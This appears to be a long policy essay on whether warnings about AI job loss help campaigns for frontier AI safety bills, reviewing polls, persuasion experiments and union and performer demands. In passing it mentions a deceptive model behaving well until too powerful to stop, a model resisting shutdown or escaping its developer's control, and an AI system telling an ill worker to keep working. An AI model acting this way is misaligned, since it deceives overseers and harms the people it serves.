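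Jedlička instead objects that the gradual scenarios leave out people's resistance and contain only feedback that makes things worse. Textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm laborers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and screenwriters went on strike over AI in 2023. He adds that AI now threatens highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing. But he acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, so this history shows that people will resist but leaves open whether they will succeed. He also expects workers whose livelihoods depend on AI to form a bloc that defends it.

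Some writers on AI alignment offer a more modest reason to count falling employment as a safety problem. They argue that a country with mass unemployment and collapsing wages will respond badly to a dangerous AI system just when it most needs working institutions. Sterri and Skjelbred add that unemployment could leave more skilled people willing to misuse AI, bring authoritarians to power and raise the risk of war. These effects are plausible, but any deep depression could produce them. Unemployment is therefore a general hazard, which a government could reduce through ordinary economic policy without regulating AI developers.

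### Workers as an early warning

The last argument treats workers in general as canaries, the way Jason George saw his fellow actors. In its mild form, it holds that workers see early how AI companies behave and can tell everyone else. PauseAI's campaign uses this argument, with local chapters collecting stories from workers, students, parents and patients to show to politicians.

Sterri and Skjelbred make a much stronger claim linking job loss to catastrophic risk. They start from the view that humanity may need a lasting ban on advanced AI research, and that governments won't impose one until people have felt some harm. Other philosophers, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, had proposed using AI accidents to rally support. Sterri and Skjelbred doubt this would work, because companies could pass off a small accident as a fixable glitch, a huge one might come too late, and a deceptive model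 might behave well until it was too powerful to stop. They argue that widespread job loss is harder to explain away, and that unions already have members in many countries who could press for an international ban.

Job losses may not give early warning of catastrophic risk, because a model could become dangerous in the laboratory long before employers had reorganized around it. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that developers need enormous investment and investors want to see profitable products, so rapid automation will probably come before models threaten humanity's survival. Their own evidence counts against this reply, since they observe that businesses have adopted AI quite slowly even though current models can already substitute for part of a great deal of knowledge work. If adoption lags that far behind ability, the warning may come too late. Investors have also been willing to fund developers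 on the promise of automation, before layoffs happen.

Sterri and Skjelbred think a fast shock would unite workers, whereas slow displacement would let politicians buy them off and leave individuals blaming themselves. In the short run, they say, the strategy might therefore mean supporting faster automation and opposing labor protections, taxes on AI deployment and a universal basic income. They grant that this is ethically dubious and might backfire if the public found out. Any union would be right to refuse an alliance on those terms. PauseAI does not propose this, but the paper shows how far the interests of workers and of people who want a ban can diverge even when both oppose the same technology.

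A simpler problem with the canary comparison is that a translator losing her clients to AI is no evidence about whether a model would resist being shut down. Miners trusted the bird because the gas that killed it would also kill them. The translator has learned that AI translates well enough for her clients.

### Two different failures

The Transformer piece calls loss of control and gradual disempowerment "natural extensions of power concentration and job displacement". One reader objected in a comment that loss of control means an AI acting against its overseers, which job displacement does not involve. The reader argued that unemployment is a governance problem, not a safety problem, and that joining the two confuses them.

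The distinction between job loss and loss of control is sound, because either can occur without the other. If researchers fully solved alignment, loss of control would no longer be a danger, but employers could replace their staff with more confidence than before. A government ban on all layoffs due to AI would protect those jobs, but a developer could still train a model that escaped its control.

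The reader's objection is weaker against gradual disempowerment. *Alignment is not all you need* allows that loss of control can be gradual as well as quick. In the gradual case, companies might hand over work and authority to AI together, which would make job loss part of the process. Even then, according to the rough notes on the paper, job loss leads to a loss of human control only if there is some misalignment.

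Hazra and colleagues argue that AI safety should cover more than catastrophic risks, because smaller harms such as inequality and lost skills can accumulate into a catastrophe, and because people are bad at judging long-term catastrophic risks. The second reason also weakens the first, since a slow slide from inequality to collapse is itself a long-term forecast. A wider definition of safety also wouldn't settle what any particular law would do.

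### Which remedies reduce which risk?

The difference between the two failures matters most when someone has to write a bill. Five measures that campaigners have proposed or might propose illustrate this.

| Measure | Job loss | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment insurance | Softens the harm but saves no jobs | No direct effect |
| Consent for digital replicas | Protects performers against unauthorized copies of themselves | No effect |
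| Human review of dismissals | Catches mistaken or unfair dismissals, but not mass redundancies | No effect on what a model can do |
| Testing before release | Little or no effect | Reduces it, if the tests find the danger and the developer must act on them |
| Halt to larger training runs | Slows future displacement | Reduces the risk from more capable models |

Hazra and colleagues want governments to expand unemployment insurance and offer retraining. Insurance pays people after they lose their jobs but doesn't change the AI model. It might help to prevent unrest. By Sterri and Skjelbred's logic, it could also do harm, because people who suffer less are less likely to demand a ban. It doesn't restore much leverage, since people living on benefits can't strike and depend on the government's goodwill.

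A digital replica law such as AB 2602 gives performers some bargaining power, because a studio has to ask before replicating them. But the studio can still hire fewer people and use synthetic characters that resemble nobody, and the law doesn't stop an AI model from helping someone build a weapon. Human review of dismissals gives workers someone to appeal to when software makes a mistake, which is one of PauseAI's complaints about automated decisions. But it doesn't prevent mass layoffs, since an employer can close a whole department and have a manager sign every dismissal letter.

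Testing before release, which SB 1047 would have required, addresses catastrophic risk but not job loss. Testers check whether a model can help with weapons or cyberattacks, or act outside its developer's control. They don't check whether it can do a paralegal's job, and a developer whose model passes can sell it to law firms. Testing at that point would also miss a danger that arose inside the company during training, which is why SB 1047 included duties that began earlier.

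Only the halt reduces both risks, because both depend on the capability it holds back. It is also the hardest to achieve, and existing models would go on replacing people. Hazra and colleagues decide against slowing progress because development may move to other countries. PauseAI calls for international coordination to address this.

People can easily confuse a halt to training AI with a limit on deploying it. Many workers might prefer a limit on deployment, since keeping AI out of offices would protect jobs at once. Sterri and Skjelbred warn that investors could keep funding research during a deployment ban, and that companies would release far more capable models all at once when it ended. If they are right, a rule that protected workers for ten years could worsen both the eventual layoffs and the catastrophic risk.

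The blog post *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk* suggests considering whether society should avoid automating some jobs, so that humans as a whole keep important kinds of power. This follows more directly from the lost-leverage argument than anything in the table. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* also places most of the work of managing this risk downstream of the developer, in how society adopts AI and whether people can meet their needs. So the argument that ties job loss most closely to catastrophe gives the least support to a frontier AI bill, which puts its duties on developers.

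The same-cause argument gives more support to such a bill. People who disagree about extinction can agree that AI companies shouldn't be the only judges of their own products, and that outsiders should see test results and hear about accidents. Whistleblower protection, which SB 53 gives to safety staff, is both a safety measure and a familiar labor right. In February 2026 PauseAI marched in London with Pull the Plug and other groups that focus on harms AI already causes. According to PauseAI (2026), a Pull the Plug spokesperson complained that people "didn't get any say" in how politicians use AI. PauseAI's British branch separately demands a global pause on frontier research.

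Many labor advocates reject that kind of remedy. The Roosevelt Institute's *A Call for Proactive, Worker-Powered AI Governance* argues that halting the current momentum would leave workers exposed to technologies that others were shaping without them. It calls for unions to bargain over surveillance, data, displacement and management by algorithm. Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (June 2026) reported that Chrissy Lynch, the president of the Massachusetts AFL-CIO, and other union leaders were calling for more action on AI but didn't support the moratorium on building data centers that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want. The building trades have a particular reason to object, because their members do the construction. A moratorium would restrict the computing power that developers need for training runs, though it would not halt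 the runs themselves.

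## Do warnings about jobs persuade people better than warnings about catastrophe?

Job warnings might win people over even if the reasoning that ties job loss to catastrophe is weak. Americans asked to choose among warnings about AI favor the ones about jobs. But researchers who show people a job warning and measure its effect have mostly found small shifts in opinion and no increase in willingness to act. No known experiment tests whether a job warning raises support for a frontier AI bill.

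### Widespread worry, low priority

A poll about AI can measure concern (whether AI worries you when a pollster brings it up), priority (where you rank it against other problems), support for a particular law, or willingness to act, for instance by signing a petition or changing your vote. Campaigners often quote a figure for one of these as if it measured another.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, cite a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 71% of Americans were concerned that AI would permanently put too many people out of work. Two of the researchers work at the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that wants the public to press for responsible AI. In June 2025 the foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland) for its report *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), and 57% were concerned about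 AI's effect on jobs. In various polls, including this one, around 60% were concerned about people losing control of AI. So jobs do not raise more concern than catastrophe does.

People give AI a much lower priority. When the foundation asked them about important problems without prompting, AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Some of the people who named unemployment may have been thinking of AI, but a politician reading the results would conclude that they wanted a jobs policy.

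A common worry can have little effect on an election. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 70 of every 100 voters worry about AI taking jobs, but 95 choose a candidate because of prices, health care or immigration. A candidate with a popular AI policy can then win over at most five of the 100, and some of those five may want less regulation.

Real figures show a similar drop between opinion and action. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Among those who had not read any political message, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. Across the whole sample, almost 43% said they would sign a petition on the subject, but only about 3% signed when the researchers gave them a link. The researchers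 calculate that 3% would come to 6.8 million signatures in the United States, but most citizens will never get a survey that ends with a link to a petition.

Public opinion of AI may have worsened since these surveys. In April 2026 Transformer cited an NBC News poll in which voters viewed AI less favorably, on balance, than they viewed ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency. The poll measured how much voters dislike AI, but not how many votes depend on it.

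People also tend to worry about AI on behalf of society more than for themselves. In a 2025 Pew survey of more than 5,200 American workers, only 32% thought AI would mean fewer job opportunities for them in the long run, less than half the share that feared for workers in general in the Reuters/Ipsos poll. Travis M. reports in *What's scaring people about AI?* that 55% of participants in a study of 16 concerns were highly concerned about AI's effects on society, and only 2.4% were more worried about themselves. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest, and most of the other concerns were close together. This weakens the idea that job warnings have an edge because most people have a job, since a typical listener hears a job warning as a claim about the country, as she would a warning about cyberattacks.

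### The case for talking about jobs

The best evidence in favor of job messages is an experiment that Trippenbach and colleagues ran on 20 and 21 October 2025 with 1,063 Americans. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each participant answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents participants from rating every message highly.

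In the October test, messages about jobs did best on average, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, and those about existential risk came last. Transformer reported, citing a Seismic poll, that existential risk is last among the public's AI concerns in every demographic group. The October results varied slightly more, with existential risk the worst or second-worst theme for most groups but fourth of six among 18- to 24-year-olds.

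The middling result for weapons matters more for legislation than the poor result for extinction. SB 1047 and SB 53 both included weapons in their definitions of the harm to prevent, and neither definition mentioned extinction. A campaigner for such a bill can talk about biological weapons without claiming that everyone will die. Trippenbach and colleagues also found that the weapons messages appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, groups a union would not usually bring in.

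Forced choice also has to rank some message last, even if participants find all 18 convincing. It measures which message people like best, and it can't show whether any message changed anyone's mind, because the researchers did not compare readers with a group that saw no message. They wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, but people predict their own actions badly, as the petition results suggest. While 43% offered to sign, 3% did. Each theme had only three messages, so one poor message could also lower a theme's average. A single message about an AI therapist pulled the mental health average well below zero, the point at which people pick a message as best and worst equally often.

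The researchers explain the result by saying that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage more with things they can relate to their own lives. They therefore recommend mobilizing people around everyday harms, so that politicians feel pressure to adopt measures against all of AI's risks. The jobs part of this plan may not work, because participants in the researchers' own focus groups cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

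### Support for a bill depends on the question

The campaign for SB 1047 relied heavily on David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), in which 77% of voters were in favor. The firm interviewed 800 likely voters in May 2024, and its summary does not name a client. The interviewers described a proposal that would make companies test their most powerful AI systems for catastrophic dangers, such as shutting down the power grid or creating biological weapons, and add reasonable safeguards. They did not name the bill or give an argument against it. The poll therefore shows that voters liked the idea of safety testing, but not whether they would have supported SB 1047 after hearing from its critics.

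The firm also found that 86% called AI safety rules an important priority for California. But it didn't ask people to compare them with housing or schools, so the result is better evidence of concern about AI safety than of how people rank it among other issues.

Opponents of SB 1047 also had a poll. Rosenblatt (2024), in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, reported that 46% of likely voters opposed the bill and 28% supported it. His firm, Bold Decision, had told them that small start-ups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines and that the bill could drive "investment and jobs away from California". It gave no argument in favor. The warning about start-ups was misleading, since the bill applied only to very expensive models. The poll used job loss as an argument against the bill, and campaigners who ask voters to judge an AI law by its effect on employment can expect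 the industry to reply that the law itself will eliminate jobs.

The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), which campaigns for policies against catastrophic AI risks, ran polls that gave respondents arguments for and against SB1047. AIPI (2024) found 59% support and 20% opposition in July, even though respondents had heard that the bill might push companies out of the state. AIPI wrote the questions for a second poll in September with Dean Ball, a Mercatus Center researcher who was skeptical of regulating AI. It reported the results in *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

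| Poll in California | Sample | What respondents heard | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, May 2024 | 800 likely voters | The case for safety testing only | 77% | Not given |
| AIPI, July 2024 | 1,000 people online | Arguments from both sides | 59% | 20% |
| Rosenblatt, August 2024 | 1,005 likely voters | Arguments against only | 28% | 46% |
| AIPI and Ball, September 2024 | 1,018 likely voters | Arguments from both sides | 62% | 25% |

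The two balanced polls are the most trustworthy, and they put support at about 60%. Supporters won that clear majority with arguments about weapons and cyberattacks. The campaign claimed that 80% of Americans supported the bill, but that figure came from a YouGov poll of 1,136 voters. Economic Security Project Action, a cosponsor of the bill, announced the poll in *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024), a press release that does not quote the question.

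More recent polls have found similar majorities. In a poll paid for by Anthropic, 75% of Massachusetts voters supported a state bill that would make major developers create safety frameworks, according to GBH's *Most Mass. voters support proposed AI regulations now up for debate* (2026). Lundgren and Tallberg's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) was not written to promote a campaign. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, showing them pairs of made-up regulatory proposals with randomly varied features. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety ahead of innovation than one that put innovation first. This preference was about as strong for AI in the workplace as for AI in policing and war. Support for regulation did not differ by occupation, as it should have if workers with more to lose were keener on regulation.

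Unions can point to even larger majorities for the workplace AI rules they want. In April 2026 Liz Shuler, the president of the AFL-CIO, presented a survey of more than 1,200 workers. Broadband Breakfast's *AFL-CIO President Calls AI 'Single Biggest Threat to Working People'* (2026) reported that 95% wanted a human to make decisions on hiring, firing and pay, and 94% thought employers should tell workers if AI was monitoring them. Only 7% said their employers had done so. Majorities that large usually mean that respondents heard no drawbacks, and employers would certainly name some. The questions were also about workplace AI laws, so they don't show whether workers who want a human to decide on dismissals care if a developer publishes a plan for handling catastrophic risk.

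Because most voters already favor safety rules for AI developers, a campaign has limited room to raise support by talking about jobs. It still needs voters to make the issue a priority and act on it, so the most useful experiments measure those outcomes.

### What a job warning changes

Battiston and colleagues randomly assigned people to four groups. One group read a statement by an invented politician who warned that AI and automation would destroy jobs and worsen working conditions, and who promised to protect workers. Another read an optimistic statement about productivity and new jobs, a third read a balanced one, and a control group read nothing. Readers had to answer questions about the text correctly before continuing, so they probably paid more attention than they would to a politician on the news.

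The job warning raised the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, and the share who mentioned job losses as a reason by 12.1 points. It had much less effect on support for particular policies. Support for stricter regulation and for breaking up technology monopolies rose slightly, but it rose by a similar amount among people who had read the optimistic statement, so any mention of AI's importance seems to have been enough to raise it.

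The job warning had no significant effect on willingness to sign a petition, so it fits poorly with the researchers' conclusion that politicizing AI discourages people from mobilizing. They based that conclusion on the optimistic and balanced statements, which reduced willingness by about 3 and 3.5 points. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the groups no longer differed in what policies they wanted. Donald Trump had won the American election in the meantime, and the effects of reading a single page of text were unlikely to last through that.

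The political scientist Baobao Zhang reached a similar result before chatbots were common. In three studies, she told people about the threat of automation to see whether they would blame machines instead of foreigners for lost jobs. They did not, and Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reported that they still opposed immigration and trade after seeing evidence that automation threatened far more jobs. Zhang said in the Berkman Klein Center's summary of the work, *No Rage Against Machines* (2019), that support for policies to prepare workers had not risen either.

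Zhang and Anil Menon returned to the subject in March 2024 with an experiment on 2,440 American adults. They told three groups that experts expected AI able to replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a fourth group no date. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that people who had read a forecast worried slightly more about losing their jobs, but their support for retraining, a universal basic income and other government responses hardly changed. Only the 2060 forecast raised worry significantly on its own, perhaps because people found it more believable. A campaigner who says AI will take people's jobs next year may therefore get a weaker response than one who says it will happen within a generation.

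These studies may understate how much job warnings help campaigners, because they mostly measured support for help to workers, such as retraining, and a person who wants to restrain AI companies might not care about retraining. Battiston and colleagues describe an experiment by Anelli and colleagues (2025) in which workers watched a video of a chatbot doing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. The video affected their support for an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for traditional redistribution. It showed workers a threat to their own jobs, while the invented politician talked about the economy. A campaign with the money to show every paralegal a machine drafting a contract might do better than one that quotes national forecasts.

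In *Rage Against the Machine?* (2024), Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia had British adults of working age use generative AI. Using it didn't make them feel more at risk, and it improved their opinion of the technology, yet their support for progressive social policy rose. So AI can change people's political views without making them more afraid of losing their jobs.

Evidence can also weaken a warning about jobs. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave Americans and Germans scientific information about the likely effects of automation on the labor market, and their worries fell. The information shifted their policy preferences in opposite directions, depending on what they had believed beforehand. The first version of the paper dates from 2022, before ChatGPT, and information about today's systems might be less reassuring. Still, opponents can easily rebut a campaign that exaggerates job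 losses.

### What a catastrophe warning changes

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI is already causing, as critics of AI safety campaigns often complain. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five news items about existential risks, others saw items about present harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group saw none.

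After reading the existential-risk items, people rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The change is modest, but it came from five headlines and short introductions, and it is evidence against the theory that people defend themselves against any message about mass death. These readers did not consistently worry less about present harms. In the first experiment they rated AI as more capable of causing them. In the second they rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance after the researchers corrected for multiple tests, and the third experiment did not confirm it.

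Participants in every group were more concerned about present harms, including bias, misinformation and job losses, than about existential risk. This matches the ranking in Trippenbach and colleagues' test.

AI safety campaigners, though, worry about the opposite distraction, that people who hear about jobs will forget about catastrophes. The regressions Hoes and Gilardi describe estimate the effects of existential-risk stories, so they don't settle this. Job loss was also only one of several present harms in their study. The paper therefore doesn't prove that a campaign can add jobs to its message without distracting people from catastrophes.

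### Does it matter who gives the warning?

SAG-AFTRA's letter and the artists' appeal for SB 1047 relied on the idea that some people are worth listening to. Researchers have tested messages about AI far more often than messengers. The closest thing to a test of messengers for a frontier AI bill is the September 2024 poll by AIPI and Ball.

After asking about SB 1047 with arguments from both sides, the pollsters asked again and named some of the bill's supporters and critics. The supporters included SEIU's California council, Elon Musk, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI. The critics included Nancy Pelosi and London Breed. The share of people who sided with the supporters fell from 62% to 48%, while the share who sided with the critics rose from 25% to 33%. Among Democrats, the voters most likely to trust a union, agreement with the supporters fell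 from 68% to 50%. Among Republicans, it fell only from 53% to 47%.

The poll can't show that endorsements backfire, because everyone got both questions, the second one also contained new arguments, and people heard all the names together. Democrats may have been put off by Musk or swayed by Pelosi, and SEIU may have stopped the figure from falling further. To measure SEIU's effect, the pollsters would have had to name the union to only some people. They didn't mention any actors.

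Other evidence is about trust in general. Shuler said that workers trusted unions more than political parties or technology companies, though a union leader has reason to say so. Battiston and colleagues had a politician deliver the warning, which may have weakened it. David Binder Research found that 66% of likely California voters did not trust AI developers to pay enough attention to safety. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network and used to work in television, told Transformer that the safety movement needs "regular people" to talk about AI in their own communities. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research since the 1940s on how opinion leaders influence the people around them, which gives Sherman's idea some support. A shop steward might be more persuasive than a film star, but nobody has compared them on this subject.

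### The experiment that campaigners need

A useful experiment would give people different warnings and then ask all of them about the same frontier AI bill. Researchers have already used the main parts of this design. In *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), people read one of six invented newspaper articles about factory robots. Each article was positive or negative and focused on employment, safety or autonomy. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), people gave their views before and after reading a packet of articles, and one of the packets was about large-scale dangers from AI.

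To test these warnings on support for a frontier AI bill, researchers would need six groups. Five would each read a different warning: job loss, worker protection, consent for creative workers, weapons and cyberattacks, or loss of control. The sixth would read nothing. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in support from 60% to 65%, they would need about 1,500 people in each group, or 9,000 in all, which is fewer than Battiston and colleagues recruited. They could also attribute each warning at random to a union leader, an actor, an AI scientist or nobody. The sample would be large enough to compare the speakers overall, but not to tell whether an actor is especially persuasive about consent.

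Everyone would then read the same accurate description of a bill like SB 53, with the best arguments on both sides, including the claim that it would drive jobs out of the state. The researchers would ask whether people supported it, where they ranked it among other issues, and whether it would change their vote. They would also offer a real petition and record signatures by group, whereas Battiston and colleagues could only trace clicks on the link. A second survey some weeks later would show whether any effects had lasted.

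To learn more about whether job warnings redirect support, the researchers could tell people that the legislature had time for only one AI law this year and ask them to choose between the frontier AI bill and a workplace AI law. A job warning might raise support for both and still make people more likely to choose the workplace law. A campaign that used it would then gain supporters who preferred a different bill.

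## What do unions and performers want from AI law?

Unions have their own legislative program, aimed mainly at employers. They want a say when a company brings in AI, limits on how managers use it, and help for people who lose their jobs to it. Performers want consent and pay when somebody copies them. A few of these demands would also bind the companies that build frontier models, but unions could win most of their program through laws that do nothing about catastrophic risk.

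### The AFL-CIO's principles

In October 2025, the AFL-CIO, whose 65 unions represent nearly 15 million workers, set out eight priorities in the four-page statement *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The first is collective bargaining, in which a union and an employer negotiate a contract on pay and conditions. The federation wants employers to negotiate before they adopt new technology. If jobs disappear, it wants workers to get advance notice, income support and retraining. It also wants to stop employers from using AI against unions, for instance with surveillance software that alerts a manager when somebody says the word "union".

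The federation also wants limits on AI in the workplace. Employers would have to tell workers what data they collect and get their consent. A person would have to review automated decisions, and workers could appeal decisions about scheduling, discipline, pay, hiring and firing. In an April 2026 speech reported by Broadband Breakfast, the federation's president, Liz Shuler, described a worker who felt ill, got a message from an AI system to keep working or risk dismissal, and died. She argued that a human supervisor would have had the common sense to step in.

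The other priorities cover copyright, union-run training, a role for workers in publicly funded AI research, explanations of automated decisions, government purchasing, and civil rights and elections. In a small example of the research role, SB 53 gave labor organizations seats in planning a public computing cluster.

Some passages in the AFL-CIO's principles could apply to AI developers as well as employers. The AFL-CIO wants organizations to test AI systems before and during use. It also wants whistleblower protection, and legal liability with significant financial penalties when a system harms workers or the public. SB 1047 had clauses on all of these. But the principles don't specify who should do the testing or what to test for, and they don't mention biological weapons, attacks on infrastructure or AI that escapes human control. The AFL-CIO can support a frontier AI bill without contradicting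 its principles, but the principles give it no particular reason to prioritize one.

Labor leaders also use "AI safety" more broadly than campaigners against catastrophe do. In its launch statement, the AFL-CIO called for "worker-centered AI safety" and criticized production quotas set by algorithms and the loss of privacy at work. In the same statement, Lorena Gonzalez, who leads the California Federation of Labor Unions, described unregulated AI as an existential threat to "workers, the public and humanity". She may well have meant this literally, since her federation had backed SB 1047 and SB 53, but the principles she was promoting contain no clause about a threat to humanity.

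### Congress, the states and the bargaining table

On 28 April 2026, the day of Shuler's speech, a coalition wrote to Congress asking that any broad federal AI law address the effects on workers, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Joins 40 Groups Calling on Congress to Center Workers* (2026). The groups praised existing bills on civil rights, workplace surveillance and labor-market data, and asked a new House Democratic commission on AI to listen to members who know about labor protections. The federation's summary is about how employers use AI and includes no call for duties on the companies that train models.

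The labor program also has some Republican support. FedScoop's *Federal AI policy needs labor-centric approach, lawmakers tell White House* reported that Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, and Representative Brian Fitzpatrick, a Pennsylvania Republican, had asked President Trump to follow the AFL-CIO's principles. They called collective bargaining a "central avenue" for workers to shape how employers use AI. Trump's administration was unlikely to be receptive, because it had been especially hostile to collective bargaining by federal employees.

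With little prospect of a federal law, unions have turned to the states, where they have also lost some fights. The AFL-CIO's *Labor Leaders Call on State Governments to Protect Workers from AI* describes a California union bill that would have prevented "robot bosses" from firing workers without human oversight. Both chambers passed it in 2025, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. The same year, he signed SB 53, a frontier AI bill that California's unions had supported.

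Unions can also win rules on AI through contracts, without new legislation. *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* is a November 2026 brief that the Economic Policy Institute, a labor-friendly think tank, produced with the AFL-CIO's technology institute and two other groups. It argues that workers are best placed to identify what AI does to their jobs, and that unions have already won limits on surveillance and protections against displacement. It recommends strengthening bargaining through laws such as the PRO Act, a long-stalled federal bill that would make it easier to organize a union.

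Contracts can be more precise than statutes, because the people who negotiate them know the workplace. But they leave out most workers, since only about one American worker in ten belongs to a union. Randi Weingarten, the president of the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), raised a similar problem at a Capitol Hill event in April 2026, when she asked why "we" should be "doing this contract by contract" when the issue was national. Bargaining is even less suited to catastrophic risk. A hospital's contract with its nurses can govern the software on the ward, but it can't control how a developer in San Francisco tests its next model.

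### Consent and pay for performers

SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, has made narrower demands than the AFL-CIO and has won more of them. Under the contract that ended its 2023 strike, a studio that makes a digital replica with an actor's participation and uses it in the same film needs the actor's consent and must pay for the days the actor would otherwise have worked. A studio that builds a replica from existing footage must get the actor's consent and bargain over the price.

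Synthetic performers are computer-generated characters that don't resemble any particular actor. They are harder to deal with because nobody can give or refuse consent. The contract instead requires the studio to notify the union and bargain with it. This gives the union some influence over whether actors are replaced, but much less than an actor's right to refuse would.

The union also backs laws that extend the same principle to people its contracts don't cover. California's AB 2602 applies it to performers' contracts, and AB 1836 applies it to the dead. In Congress, SAG-AFTRA has backed the NO FAKES Act, which would give everyone a federal right over digital copies of their voice and likeness. The bill could help film stars, but also a schoolgirl whose classmates have made a fake video of her.

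In its principles, the AFL-CIO also says developers shouldn't train AI on creative works without explicit consent and compensation, because creative workers depend on intellectual property rights for their pay, health care and pensions. Unlike a rule on replicas, this would directly affect frontier developers, who train their models on enormous collections of text, images and sound. It might make training more expensive, but it wouldn't make the finished model safer.

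Performers' interests also differ. A famous actor can license her replica for a lot of money, and a law that requires her consent gives her something to sell. An extra has little bargaining power and may lose work to the star's replica or to a synthetic crowd even if nobody copies him.

### A tax on AI companies

Senator Mark Kelly, a possible 2028 presidential candidate, introduced the Make AI Work for Americans Act on 24 September 2026. It deals with workers who have already lost out. He had first proposed its central idea, an "AI Horizon Fund", in a roadmap a year earlier. The roadmap's announcement, *Kelly Releases AI for America*, cited a possible 12 million job transitions by 2030 and promised to answer the neglected question of "how to pay for it".

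Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026) reports that under the bill, Congress would first put $30 billion into the fund, which would repay the Treasury over time. The fund would then draw on three new taxes on the largest technology companies, covering digital advertising revenue, AI usage (measured by the data that models generate) and AI firms' "excess profits". Kelly's office did not immediately respond when asked how much the taxes would raise in a year, so it is hard to judge whether the fund could meet its promises.

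The fund would pay for several things:

- grants for paid service that leads to careers in work that relies on human judgment, trust or physical presence;
- support for small businesses and entrepreneurs;
- unemployment benefits of at least 75% of a worker's previous wage for 26 weeks.

A council that included experts from labor, higher education and workforce development would oversee it.

The unemployment benefit is the easiest part to price. Someone who had earned $1,000 a week would receive at least $750 a week, or $19,500 over the full 26 weeks. If the fund paid all of that, $30 billion would cover about 1.5 million such workers. In practice it would cover more, because state unemployment insurance already pays part of the bill and many people who change jobs never claim benefits. Even so, mass displacement on the scale Kelly's roadmap imagined would require substantial tax revenue beyond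 the initial $30 billion.

The union supporters listed in Senator Mark Kelly's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) are the AFT, the Teamsters and two Arizona locals, Teamsters Local 104 and United Food and Commercial Workers Local 99. Teamsters president Sean O'Brien praised the bill for putting working people "at the table", and Local 104 welcomed its support for apprenticeships. Unions have a direct interest in that support because they could expect to run some of the programs the bill would fund. The AFL-CIO describes the labor movement's network of training centers as the largest training institution in the country after the Department of Defense.

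The bill had no cosponsors when Kelly introduced it, and it competes with other proposals. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a one-time tax that AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales would pay in stock. The government would end up with half of each company, including voting shares, and a public fund would pay dividends to taxpayers and support health care, housing and education. House Democrats have a third approach, a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process and generate.

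AI executives have been fairly open to sharing the proceeds of AI. According to Fortune (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested that the government could take 3% of the revenue from model usage and redistribute it, which he called reasonable though against his economic interest. OpenAI's Sam Altman met Sanders to discuss a public stake in the company. Developers may find a tax easier to accept than a binding safety test, because a tax costs them money but lets them build and release whatever they like.

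Shuler was less enthusiastic about public ownership. When Semafor's Eleanor Mueller asked her in June about Trump's version of the idea, in which AI firms would give the federal government equity, she said it had not "necessarily been our vision". She cares more about workers' power over how companies use AI than about a dividend. A dividend would not give workers a say over the software that monitors them on the job.

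Roll Call also points out that both Kelly's and Sanders's plans would give the government a stake in AI firms' success. Kelly's fund would need those firms to keep earning high profits. This is awkward for an alliance with safety campaigners, because a law that held back the most profitable new models could also reduce the money for displaced workers.

### Which demands would bind frontier developers?

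The table compares labor's demands with what AI safety groups have asked for, judging by SB 1047, SB 53 and PauseAI's campaign.

| Labor demand | Legal tool | Do safety groups ask for it? | Does it bind frontier developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation before an employer adopts AI | Union contracts, the PRO Act | No | Only as employers |
| Human review of hiring, firing and discipline | Workplace AI law, union contracts | Not in their bills, though PauseAI criticizes automated decisions | Only as employers |
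| Consent and pay for digital replicas | Digital replica law, the actors' contract | Not in their bills | Only if they make or distribute a replica |
| Consent and pay for training data | Copyright law | Not in their bills | Yes |
| Income support and training | Taxes and a public fund, as in Kelly's bill | No | As taxpayers, with no duties about safety |
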